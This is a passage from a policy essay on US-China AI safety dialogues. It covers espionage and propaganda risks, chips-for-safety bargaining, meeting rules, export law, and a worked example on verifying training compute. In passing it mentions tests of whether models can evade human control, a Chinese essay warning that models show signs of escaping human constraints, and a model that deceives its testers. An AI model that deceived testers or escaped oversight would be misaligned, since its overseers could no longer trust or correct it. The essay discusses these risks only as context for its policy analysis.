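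Some former American officials openly want to learn such things. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that talks let Americans see how China is developing AI and "what are their successes and failures". Chow reports that Chu also asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was talking about official dialogue, but a Chinese security officer could reasonably suspect the same motive behind an unofficial one.

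Chu's argument is stronger for plans and failures than for technical weaknesses, because Americans can look for weaknesses in an open Chinese model by attacking it themselves. But Chinese delegates have good reason to be careful when discussing plans and failures, and officials may mention only the successes that Beijing wants Washington to hear about.

The same reasoning about added risk applies to Beijing. A Tsinghua professor may not know how many restricted chips Alibaba owns and so couldn't reveal the number, but an Alibaba engineer who does know could tell the Americans something they may have been trying to find out for years.

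## How could AI safety dialogues be used for propaganda or influence?

Moscow got its best publicity from Pugwash in 1957 without learning any secrets there. A government could likewise use an AI dialogue without collecting any information. It could send people who secretly work for its intelligence service, trade safety promises for something else it wants, or publicise the meetings to its advantage.

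### Institutes with ties to intelligence services

The Australian researcher Alex Joske has done some of the most detailed work on Chinese intermediaries. In *Spies and Lies* (2022), he argued that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, used apparently independent organisations to convince influential foreigners that a more powerful China would be no threat. One of his main examples is the China Reform Forum, which promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise" to American scholars and former officials in the 2000s. Joske concluded that ministry officers managed its foreign contacts.

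He makes a stronger case about who controlled the forum than about what it achieved. Many Americans already wanted to trade with China and hoped that trade would make it more liberal, so they might have believed China would rise peacefully even without the forum.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank in Beijing, has a better-known connection to the Ministry of State Security. A 2011 US government profile described it as affiliated with the ministry, and specialists usually call it one of the ministry's bureaus. Geng Huichang, who led CICIR in the early 1990s, became minister of state security in 2007. The People's Liberation Army has its own intermediaries. In 2013 Mark Stokes and Russell Hsiao of the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank, traced one friendship association to the army's political department. The association had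 been hosting meetings between retired Chinese and American generals.

Talking to CICIR could still be useful despite its connection to the security ministry. From 2009 it held a regular dialogue on cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Guardian reported in 2012 that the two had organised exercises the year before in which American and Chinese officials discussed how they would respond to a cyberattack. An institute close to the ministry could presumably pass on what it heard to the right people, and Weisskopf valued obedient Soviet delegates for the same reason. The Americans also knew whom they were dealing with. The China Reform Forum was more deceptive because its guests could easily have taken it for an ordinary policy institute.

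No public evidence shows that an intelligence service runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety or the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. This is only mildly reassuring, since Joske's book appeared well over a decade after the China Reform Forum's busiest years. Military ties are easier to find. A vice-president of Tsinghua wrote in 2018 about the university's work on military AI, so a Tsinghua professor may have colleagues who work for the army. A professor at an American university with Pentagon contracts may too. Such ties are a good reason for participants to be careful about what they tell each other, but they don't show that anyone is following instructions.

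The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service wants Western countries to treat Russian think tanks much like Russian state media, which they have restricted with sanctions. It says the think tanks' representatives repeat talking points from the Kremlin or intelligence services as "ostensibly independent experts". A similar policy toward China would keep out some disguised officials but would also end conversations like the one about cyberattacks.

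### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China in return for Chinese promises to make AI safer. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Chinese delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks wanted the restrictions lifted, and that Washington rejected such a deal then and should do so again.

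It isn't clear that China ever made a formal proposal at Geneva, since public accounts describe only a complaint. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese objected strongly to chip controls, while the Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China. PBS also reported that China wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which could have sidelined the United States.

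Singer considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. The main practical objection to trading chips for safety is that China could use the chips at once, perhaps to train the dangerous systems the deal was about, while the United States would have to wait and see whether China kept its promises. France made a similar mistake in Wuhan when it handed over a finished laboratory before its scientists had got access. Offering chips for safety measures would also give Beijing a reason to delay precautions it might otherwise take for its own protection. A column in the Jewish World Review argues that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and that safety talks should be kept entirely separate from the economic contest.

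The United States has weakened its negotiating position by selling access to chips. In August 2025 President Trump let Nvidia and AMD, two American chipmakers, sell some AI chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Fortune (2025). A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why the United States will relax its controls for money but not for safety, and the best answer is that revenue is easier to measure than gains in safety.

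The 2026 talks do not seem to have produced such a deal. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Bessent said afterwards that China could still buy nothing better than the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, and had ordered few of them, AsiaOne reported. If Chinese companies don't want the chips they can already buy, the US will not get much on safety in return for small concessions on chips.

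Scientists can influence this bargaining without making any offers themselves. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose writer has taken part in track II talks, lists American chip restrictions among the main concerns of Chinese policymakers and companies. It also reports that Chinese analysts commonly argue that China can hardly trust American safety proposals while the restrictions keep getting tighter. This may be an honest description of opinion in Beijing, but a delegate whose government wanted cheaper chips would also have reason to say it. An American who repeated the argument at home would be spreading China's case against the restrictions, whether or not the delegate was sincere.

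### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talking to China but warns that talks can lead to binding limits that only one side obeys. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while its former partners had planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union secretly breached the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street thinks cheating would be even easier with AI, which has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" for inspectors to measure. It recommends crisis channels and voluntary norms rather than binding limits, citing the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

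The examples are less one-sided than R Street suggests. Japan gave notice in December 1934 but remained bound until the end of 1936, so the treaty gave the other countries two years' warning. The treaty was also not the only reason the United States was short of ships, since Congress did not authorise building up to the limits until 1934. The United States had already given up its biological weapons before the convention existed. The convention's lack of inspections is a reason not to sign an AI agreement that nobody can check. The hotline itself began with a memorandum that American and Soviet representatives signed in June 1963.

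Computing power might be a rough equivalent of tonnage, since training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips but would learn little from this about how safe the resulting models were. R Street is therefore right about most of what governments would want to promise, but wrong to rule out every signed commitment.

Chris McGuire, who wants agreements that constrain both countries, disagrees most directly with R Street. Most other specialists fall between them. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI and replied, "The short answer is no." He said that the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the necessary data, and he preferred standards and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested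 starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported both remarks. Matt Sheehan's plan for safety "in parallel", published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), also has modest goals. If neither country's precautions depend on the other's, neither can use them to bargain for concessions.

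### One meeting, two accounts

American and Chinese officials described the same talks differently in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

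Bessent said his September talks with He Lifeng in New York focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, put AI in its headline, but *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade until its last sentence, which says only that the teams also discussed AI.

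The White House publicised the Washington summit that followed more energetically than China did. American officials announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The Chinese statement afterwards was one page long and light on detail (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also claimed that both countries had adopted the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it respected Trump's term and attached importance to it (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026), politely avoiding either adopting the term or contradicting him.

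The difference was more serious in Shenzhen. Bessent called the leaders' agreement on military AI a major achievement of the trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it. In the article's only sentence on AI, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, and short official summaries leave a lot out. But an outsider who wants to hold China to the military AI agreement has only an American official's statement as evidence that it exists.

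In all these cases the Americans claimed more than the Chinese did, which doesn't look like the Soviet press campaign of 1957. Beijing still got some publicity. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Xi calls for AI safety, while Trump speaks about stable relations and says that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". A Chinese reader would see a responsible leader persuading a difficult partner, and a reader in a developing country might see the same.

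Bessent also used the talks to argue that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Earlier he had told another interviewer that he did not think "we would be having the same discussions" if China were as far ahead as the United States is, according to Domino Theory. Such remarks use a safety dialogue to promote winning the race, and they give Chinese sceptics something to quote.

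### Who quotes the scientists

Each side can also select from what independent experts say. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, did not report only the agreeable remarks from the Brookings event. Its long article included Lewis's scepticism about arms control. It also added a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that leading Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmarks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure had little to do with how to run a safety dialogue, but readers would learn from it that China was catching up.

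The scientists' joint statements are used in similar ways. The text from the 2024 Beijing meeting is known in English mainly for its red lines, but its Chinese host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, promoted it as the "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety", a title that honours the city and, indirectly, the academy. The 2025 meeting in Shanghai took place just before the city's World AI Conference, where Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The presence of foreign scientists warning about AI gave the proposal a favourable setting, though no public evidence shows that anyone planned this. Western supporters also use the statements, citing the Chinese signatures to answer the common objection that China would ignore any safety rules.

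That objection matters in American politics, so politicians there have reasons to seek out Chinese scientists. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI development, publicly invited Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to discuss AI safety. If Chinese experts are worried too, an American pause looks less like surrender. Opponents of regulation also invoke China, but they argue that the United States should not accept rules while its rival races ahead.

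Developers of advanced AI gain from being seen as responsible. Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls, also benefits commercially if Chinese competitors have fewer chips, though that doesn't make its argument for them wrong. Domino Theory describes the concern that in a close race both governments might avoid safety rules "for fear of falling behind". Singer wants Washington to use the companies' expertise in preparing for talks but to watch for self-interest. There is little evidence yet that companies use the unofficial dialogues for publicity. When staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, the public learned of it from the *Financial Times* months later.

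### Is Chinese concern about AI sincere?

Some American sceptics suspect that Chinese officials and scientists talk about AI risk mainly to slow the United States down. Beijing would benefit if American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't. R Street warns that any limits the United States accepts would help others catch up.

But the plan would have to influence Americans, whose fear of AI comes mostly from Western scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. The Trump administration has responded to Chinese progress by resisting new guardrails. So if the concern is staged, it hasn't achieved much so far.

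There is also evidence of concern inside China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results were similar to what his company had found, according to Singer. A government could encourage such research for prestige, but it would not need real tests, with results foreigners can compare with their own, just to fake concern. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That is weaker evidence, because a government can announce a law without making anyone obey it. China's existing rules do burden its companies, but much of what they enforce is the party's control over information.

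The most striking evidence is an essay that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the same month under a title that translates as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, and a government that only wanted to frighten Americans would have little reason to alarm its own officials. But the essay also had a diplomatic use, because China is campaigning for the UN to have a bigger role in global AI governance.

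China's actions don't always match these warnings. Its companies keep releasing powerful models openly, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Chinese officials may think today's models are not yet dangerous enough to restrict, or they may care more about competing.

Chinese observers have the same suspicion about the United States. According to Geopolitechs, some argue that if the United States were really worried, it would regulate its own companies instead of racing ahead. Others believe that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and prefers pressure when its lead is large. American participants reply that California has an AI safety law and that existing federal laws apply to AI. Judged strictly by whether their actions match their words, both governments would look insincere. More likely, each contains people who are frightened of AI and people who want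 to win, and the second group often prevails.

Better tests would look for whether China gives something up to act on its concern. The clearest sign would be Beijing stopping the release of a Chinese model because it had failed a test for dangerous abilities. Another would be China keeping its position when it gets nothing in return. Xi gave a small example in Shenzhen when he still called for coordination on AI risks three days after Washington had tightened the chip rules, though he spent only one sentence on it and gave up nothing by saying it.

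Refusing inspections, by contrast, is weak evidence of insincerity. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests could be used to collect intelligence about Chinese companies, and both sincere and insincere officials could share that fear. A scientist can use a Chinese colleague's work without knowing whether Chinese officials are sincere. If the Shanghai laboratory reports that a model can deceive its testers, an American scientist can repeat the test.

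### The charge of foreign influence

Unfounded suspicion can also do harm. If American politicians come to see AI safety as a Chinese cause, they may dismiss true warnings. In 1961, Senator Dodd's staff similarly used the loyalties of Soviet delegates to discredit the Americans who met them through Pugwash.

A milder version of this has already happened in American politics, with an ally as the target. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy and asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered under the law that covers political work for foreign interests. An organisation that holds meetings in Beijing should expect worse suspicion than a British institute. An invitation like Sanders's is an easy target, even though it was public.

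Opponents of restrictions can face the charge too. In November 2026 Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised, and China called the accusation "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Huang had left the job by 20 November. He had long argued for selling more chips to China. The allegation doesn't change the merits of that argument, but fewer people in Washington are likely to listen to it.

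Someone who accuses a safety advocate of serving China should be able to point to undisclosed money, instructions or a hidden employer. The fact that the advocate and Beijing both want limits on AI isn't enough. Moscow opposed nuclear tests in the 1950s, but that didn't make Western scientists who also opposed them Soviet agents. No public evidence shows that China directs any of the main American AI safety organisations.

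Chinese scientists face a similar danger at home and have less freedom to respond. If their colleagues believe that the United States uses safety to hold China back, a researcher who asks for stricter limits on Chinese models may seem to be helping a rival. If Americans dismissed all Chinese concern about safety as propaganda, they would make that researcher's position harder by giving officials in Beijing reason to think that precautions earn China no credit abroad.

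## Which rules lower these risks, and what do they cost?

Guest and colleagues published the first systematic list of recommendations for running AI safety dialogues in October 2023, the month Chinese and Western scientists first met at Ditchley Park. They drew on histories of Pugwash, handbooks for track II diplomacy and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering. They acknowledged that none of these closely matched AI safety dialogues. The handbooks mainly covered ending violent conflicts, and only five of Asilomar's 139 participants came from Soviet institutions. Nobody has compared similar dialogues with and without a given rule, so the evidence for each rule comes from individual cases and common sense.

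### Choosing the topic

The simplest protection against capability leakage is to choose safer topics. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that would neither help a rival build dangerous systems nor reveal how capable a country's own systems were. They suggested companies' safety frameworks, national regulation, red lines, and published research on how AI might cause a catastrophe. They also suggested a few technical subjects that would do little to advance AI capabilities, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally.

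Guest and Williams thought it safer to share tests of whether a model could evade human control than tests of whether it could help build a biological weapon. A rival has little use for a model it can't control. But they admitted that the testing methods might help someone build better AI agents, which companies now compete fiercely to do.

Even a safe topic can reveal information. If a scientist mentions that their company has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that the company's newest model is close to posing that danger.

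Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked instead for subjects on which China and the United States already agreed. Their paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compares 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in the original languages. Agreement was strongest on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting many groups about it and using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing, and there was little on privacy or legal liability.

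They also wanted governments to discuss weapons-related tests and how to keep advanced AI from non-state groups, and standards bodies to discuss the reliability of commercial products. They left newer ideas, such as registering powerful models, to track II meetings.

Agreement on paper can be shallow. One Chinese safety benchmark tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas American officials were asking whether a model made a chemical weapon easier to build. The American documents also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged the repeal and, more fundamentally, that the topics on which the two sides agree aren't necessarily those where talking would do the most good.

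A small poll in 2026 addressed that question. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in track II or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel found the participants mostly through personal contacts, so the numbers are weak evidence. The gap is still plausible, because the former officials had watched many talks with China fail and the others had chosen to work on such talks.

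The topics the panel rated highest for feasibility and value combined included chemical and biological weapons and the risk from non-state groups. Details on these subjects are among the most dangerous to share, so a dialogue that avoids everything sensitive may be left with minor topics such as user manuals. A sensible compromise is for scientists to discuss what should count as a warning sign and for officials with security clearances to handle the tests. But this leaves the hardest technical questions to governments, which made little progress in Geneva in 2024, partly because one of them had not sent technical experts.

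### Limiting the detail

Guest and colleagues recommend keeping discussion as conceptual as possible and having written guidelines against sharing technical insights that could speed up AI development. For example, a speaker could say that a model behaved better when it recognised a test, but not describe the unpublished method used to train it. A chair who knows the field can interrupt when someone gets too specific.

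This mainly protects against carelessness. It would not stop a participant who wanted to pass information on. A chair might also react too late, since Rudakov needed only a few minutes to explain his idea about X-rays. It is safer to circulate papers beforehand and let each participant's employer check them, but this makes the discussion slower and less spontaneous, and participants lose some of their best evidence. As METR found when Anthropic edited its assessment, the unpublished details may be the ones that would convince a sceptic.

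### Choosing the people

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to consider leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, unless the meeting really needs them. This excludes the people with the most to leak, who are also the most knowledgeable. An organiser could instead invite an engineer to one session, on a subject the engineer can discuss safely. This is slightly demeaning to the engineer, but it limits the time another participant has to draw out sensitive information.

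They also want participants who have influence at home and can look beyond official positions. In a one-party state these qualities rarely go together. A scientist close to the leadership can carry a message to it, as Topchiev did, but is also more likely to arrive with instructions. An independent professor may speak more freely but have nobody influential to report to. A dialogue needs both kinds of participant, and the others should know which kind each person is. Guest and colleagues recommend explaining how much influence participants have over their institutions, so that nobody feels betrayed when an institution ignores its delegate.

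Checking participants' affiliations guards against officials who hide their government roles. Bucknall and colleagues report that national guidelines already tell academics to look into foreign partners' military links and to check the partners' names against sanctions lists. Organizers of a dialogue could ask everyone, Americans included, to disclose recent employers, funders and government roles, and to say whether they expect to report to an official afterwards.

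Such a form would not have exposed Pavlichenko, who would almost certainly not have disclosed KGB ties. It would show organisers the ties that honest participants declare and give them a reason to exclude anyone who had lied. It should also cover support staff, since Pavlichenko came to Pugwash as a translator and Němec served as a committee secretary. Guest and colleagues suggest hiring translators who understand machine learning, which is good advice, but such translators would also understand any technical conversations they overheard. If organisers questioned only the Chinese participants, they would offend honest scientists and miss agents with other passports.

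To reduce the risk of backlash at home, Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people with different views of the rival country. A meeting that includes a few hawks is harder to dismiss as naive, but it may be less pleasant and produce less agreement.

### Briefing and debriefing

A briefing before the meeting can warn participants about elicitation, explain what they may not discuss and tell them whom to call if somebody offers them money. Guest and Williams suggest that debriefings might help participants notice if the meeting has led them to overestimate the other side's abilities. Claims about a secret project are hard to check in conversation, and an exaggerated report could make a government race harder.

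But a debriefing can also turn a scientist into an intelligence collector. Asking afterwards whether anyone behaved suspiciously is protective, but if an official supplies questions beforehand and wants the answers afterwards, the scientist is doing what Terletsky did with Bohr. A scientist who knows that someone will ask how many chips a Chinese company owns may also gradually start steering conversations towards chips without being told to. Once colleagues suspect this, they will be careful with every American, including those who never spoke to an official.

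A complete ban on reporting home would be worse. Wiesner was useful because he told Washington what he had heard in Moscow. If participants never talk to their governments, a dialogue can influence those governments only through the newspapers. A better rule would let participants report ideas and arguments but not collect answers to an official's questions. The organisers could also write one summary for both delegations to take home, so that each government knew what the other had received.

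Nobody can enforce this rule. Chinese participants may have no choice about what they report, and an American who refuses to answer an official's questions withholds information that might be valuable. The rule would still give scientists a respectable reason to decline such questions.

### Confidential remarks, public names

Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for participants to admit doubts or try out ideas that their governments dislike. Like the closed meetings at Pugwash, it keeps remarks out of newspapers more reliably than it keeps them from officials.

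They are less sure about hiding who attended. Secrecy protects participants from attacks at home and may persuade some to come who otherwise wouldn't. But if the names leak later, the secrecy itself looks incriminating. Paul Berg, the main organiser at Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had given the conference's recommendations more legitimacy, because nobody could call it "a secretive meeting of scientists". Asilomar could safely invite journalists because its subject was laboratory safety and few of its participants came from rival states.

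Guest and colleagues suggest publishing some names and saying openly that the list is incomplete. Leaving names out seems right for scientists who would face real danger at home. Publishing everyone else's names, along with the funders and agenda, would answer most questions about the meeting's purpose. If individual remarks stayed private, participants would still speak almost as candidly, though some cautious people would stay away.

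### Neutral ground, third countries and money

When a meeting is held in a neutral country, neither side can use the role of host to arrange parades, factory tours and newspaper coverage. A neutral venue can also solve visa problems, which kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Guest and colleagues name Singapore and Switzerland as examples. But delegates can still arrive with orders to use the meeting for propaganda, as the Soviet delegates did in neutral Austria in 1958.

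Participants from other countries bring expertise and can make a dialogue look less like a contest between two powers, but they also make agreement harder. Guest and colleagues cite a count of the ten countries that produced the most AI research. Apart from the United States and China, all of them except India were clear American allies. Inviting the best foreign experts would therefore probably give the American side more support. Inviting people from countries closer to China would correct this, but might bring in less expertise.

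Independent funding protects against propaganda and backlash. Guest and colleagues recommend foundations with no strong link to a political party or to a hard or soft line on China, and cite the damage that Eaton's money did to Pugwash in the United States. Money from an AI company would raise similar doubts, since the company might gain from rules that burden its competitors. Independent funding is harder to find, as Feld learned. An organiser who has to accept money from a donor with a stake in the outcome can at least publish the donor's name and give the donor no say over the agenda.

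### What American law allows

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of the export rules that matter for AI. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is called a deemed export, because it counts as an export to that person's home country. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents. The controls also cover releases at meetings overseas, because the definition in BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* includes "oral or written exchanges" both in the United States and abroad.

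Most of what people say at a dialogue falls outside these rules, which define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An opinion about a treaty does not count. Published information is also exempt, but under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, presenting something at a meeting makes it published only if the meeting is "generally accessible to the interested public". An invitation-only dialogue is not, so keeping a meeting private to encourage candour means that presenting information there does not exempt it. Stony Brook University's *Conferences, Meetings, Seminars ("Events")* therefore requires the university's export control staff to review any event that isn't open. The easiest solution is to put a paper online before discussing it.

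Research that scientists intend to publish is also exempt, but BIS warns that the exemption ends once a researcher or company decides to keep the result private. A professor can therefore discuss a paper before it is published, but a company engineer may not be free to describe a method the company is keeping secret.

Whether the engineer would need a licence depends on the technology and on who is listening. Sharing anything the regulations cover with an organisation on the Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, usually requires one. A remark that is legal to make to a professor from an unlisted university might therefore be illegal to make to an academy scientist. The Treasury has a separate, stricter sanctions list. Americans generally may not do business with anyone on it, which could rule out paying for a participant's hotel room. BIS also restricts some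 help that Americans give to foreign military-intelligence organisations anywhere in the world, which is another reason to check affiliations.

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for sending advanced computing products and related technology to five countries, including Singapore, one of the suggested neutral venues (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The official reason was a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Scientists can still discuss AI safety in Singapore, but an American might now need a licence to explain unpublished details of a chip to the Singaporean hosts as well as the Chinese guests, so Geneva would be a simpler venue.

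The regulations also exempt some work on technical standards. This gives organisers a legal as well as a diplomatic reason to send questions about product reliability to standards bodies, as Siddiqui and colleagues advise.

The Logan Act of 1799 forbids Americans to deal with a foreign government without authorization in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have charged people under it only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and have never won a conviction. Scientists who discuss how to test a model are in no realistic danger of prosecution. A participant who offered Chinese officials a deal on chips would come closer to what the act describes, but would probably suffer more from press coverage than from legal action. Guest and colleagues advise chairs to state that participants represent only themselves and to steer discussion away from general foreign policy.

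For most scientists, these laws mainly cause delay, because someone has to read the slides and check the guest list. A cautious university lawyer may find it easier to cancel the trip.

### What participants may say together

Guest and colleagues suggest publishing a summary after a dialogue. If it shows that experts in both countries are worried, companies and officials may be less inclined to skip precautions on the assumption that the other country will too. But a joint text is the easiest part of a meeting for a government to exploit.

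Several rules would make that harder. Participants should sign as individuals, and only after having time to read the final text. They should define important terms in both languages, since Kimmel warns that "secure and controllable" AI may mean protection for users in one country and protection from foreign influence in the other. They should also list disagreements, so that nobody can present the statement as full agreement. These rules make the statement duller, and newspapers may ignore it.

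The rules should also let people decline to sign without explanation. Szilard could abstain in 1957 and expect nothing worse than teasing, but a Chinese scientist who publicly refused to sign a text the Chinese government supported might lose permission to travel. The published list should name only the signatories, not the others who were asked.

The most important rule, which is missing from Guest and colleagues' list, would forbid participants to vouch for claims that none of them could check. It would have prevented the worst mistakes scientists made in these exchanges during the Cold War. Needham could have reported what Chinese witnesses told him without certifying that it was true. The visitors to Krasnoyarsk could have published their photographs without declaring the radar legal. Participants could still pass on an unchecked claim if they named its source and said what evidence would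 confirm it. For Sverdlovsk, that evidence would have included the patients' addresses.

The rule would sometimes delay confirmation of a true claim. If a Chinese laboratory had really stopped a dangerous experiment, foreign colleagues who believed its claim could say only that the laboratory had told them so, which might not be enough to reassure a frightened government. But people are more likely to believe scientists who vouch only for what they have checked.

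### A two-day meeting on computing power

Suppose twenty scientists meet in Geneva to discuss how to verify the amount of computing power a developer used to train a model. They include specialists in computer security and cryptography, a few former arms inspectors, and people from India and Switzerland. Nobody who runs a company's training work attends. The subject is fairly safe by Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, but some parts are much safer than others.

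The basic calculation is public. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the length of the run. In an invented but realistic example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run takes about 6.9 × 10^25 operations if the chips work at 40 per cent of top speed, and about 1.04 × 10^26 at 60 per cent.

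Biden's order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, so whether the developer in this example had to report its run depends on the share of the chips' speed it used. Companies prefer to keep that share secret because it shows how good their engineering is. But 11,000 chips would perform only about 9.5 × 10^25 operations even at perfect efficiency. An inspector who could confirm the number of chips and the dates would know that the run was below the limit without learning anything about the company's efficiency.

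That works only if the developer has no other chips somewhere else. The participants would therefore spend the first day on measurement and the second on cheating. They could sort the agenda like this:

| Subject | Discuss openly | Discuss only in concept | Do not discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a run | The formula, past legal limits, what counts as one run | How an outsider might estimate efficiency | Any company's real efficiency |
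| Counting chips | Public specifications, proposals for chip registers | How to count chips without seeing the rest of a building | How many restricted chips a company has, or where |
| Recording work on the chip | Published designs and open-source tools | What a tamper-proof record would require | Unpublished chip designs or security features |
| Inspections | Lessons from arms control | What an inspector would need to see | The security of a real data centre |
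| Cheating | Known and repaired flaws | Hidden sites, false records, runs split into parts | Unrepaired flaws, or ways round current export controls |

The last column contains much of what would determine whether verification works. A method has to resist cheating, but the participants are not allowed to discuss the flaws a cheat would use. They could work around this restriction by testing a method on a small computer cluster in Switzerland, using ordinary chips and a model trained for the purpose, with each delegation trying to deceive the other. Anyone who found a flaw in a chip would report it privately to the manufacturer, and the group would discuss it after it was fixed. The seismologists in Kazakhstan did something similar with their own chemical explosions.

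Such a test would cost more than a conference and carry more risk, because one partner might hide a weakness in what they build together. It could also miss tricks that work only in a very large data centre. But it would give both countries a result they could check.

The terms of the joint statement might read:

1. We took part as individuals. Our employers, our funders and the agenda are listed below.
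2. We discussed ways to check how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The Chinese and English texts define "training run" and "computing power" in the same way.
3. We believe that an inspector who knows the number of chips and the length of a run can calculate an upper limit on the computing power used. The calculation is attached.
4. We do not know of a reliable way to rule out a hidden second site, and we disagree about how serious this problem is.
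5. We did not examine any company's records. We cannot say whether any company or government has kept to any limit.
6. We take no position on export controls or on any government's proposals for AI.
7. Anyone may quote this statement. We ask them to include points 4 and 5.

A government could still quote the third point and leave out the fourth and fifth. But any journalist or rival official could then quote the missing points, which the government's own scientists had signed.
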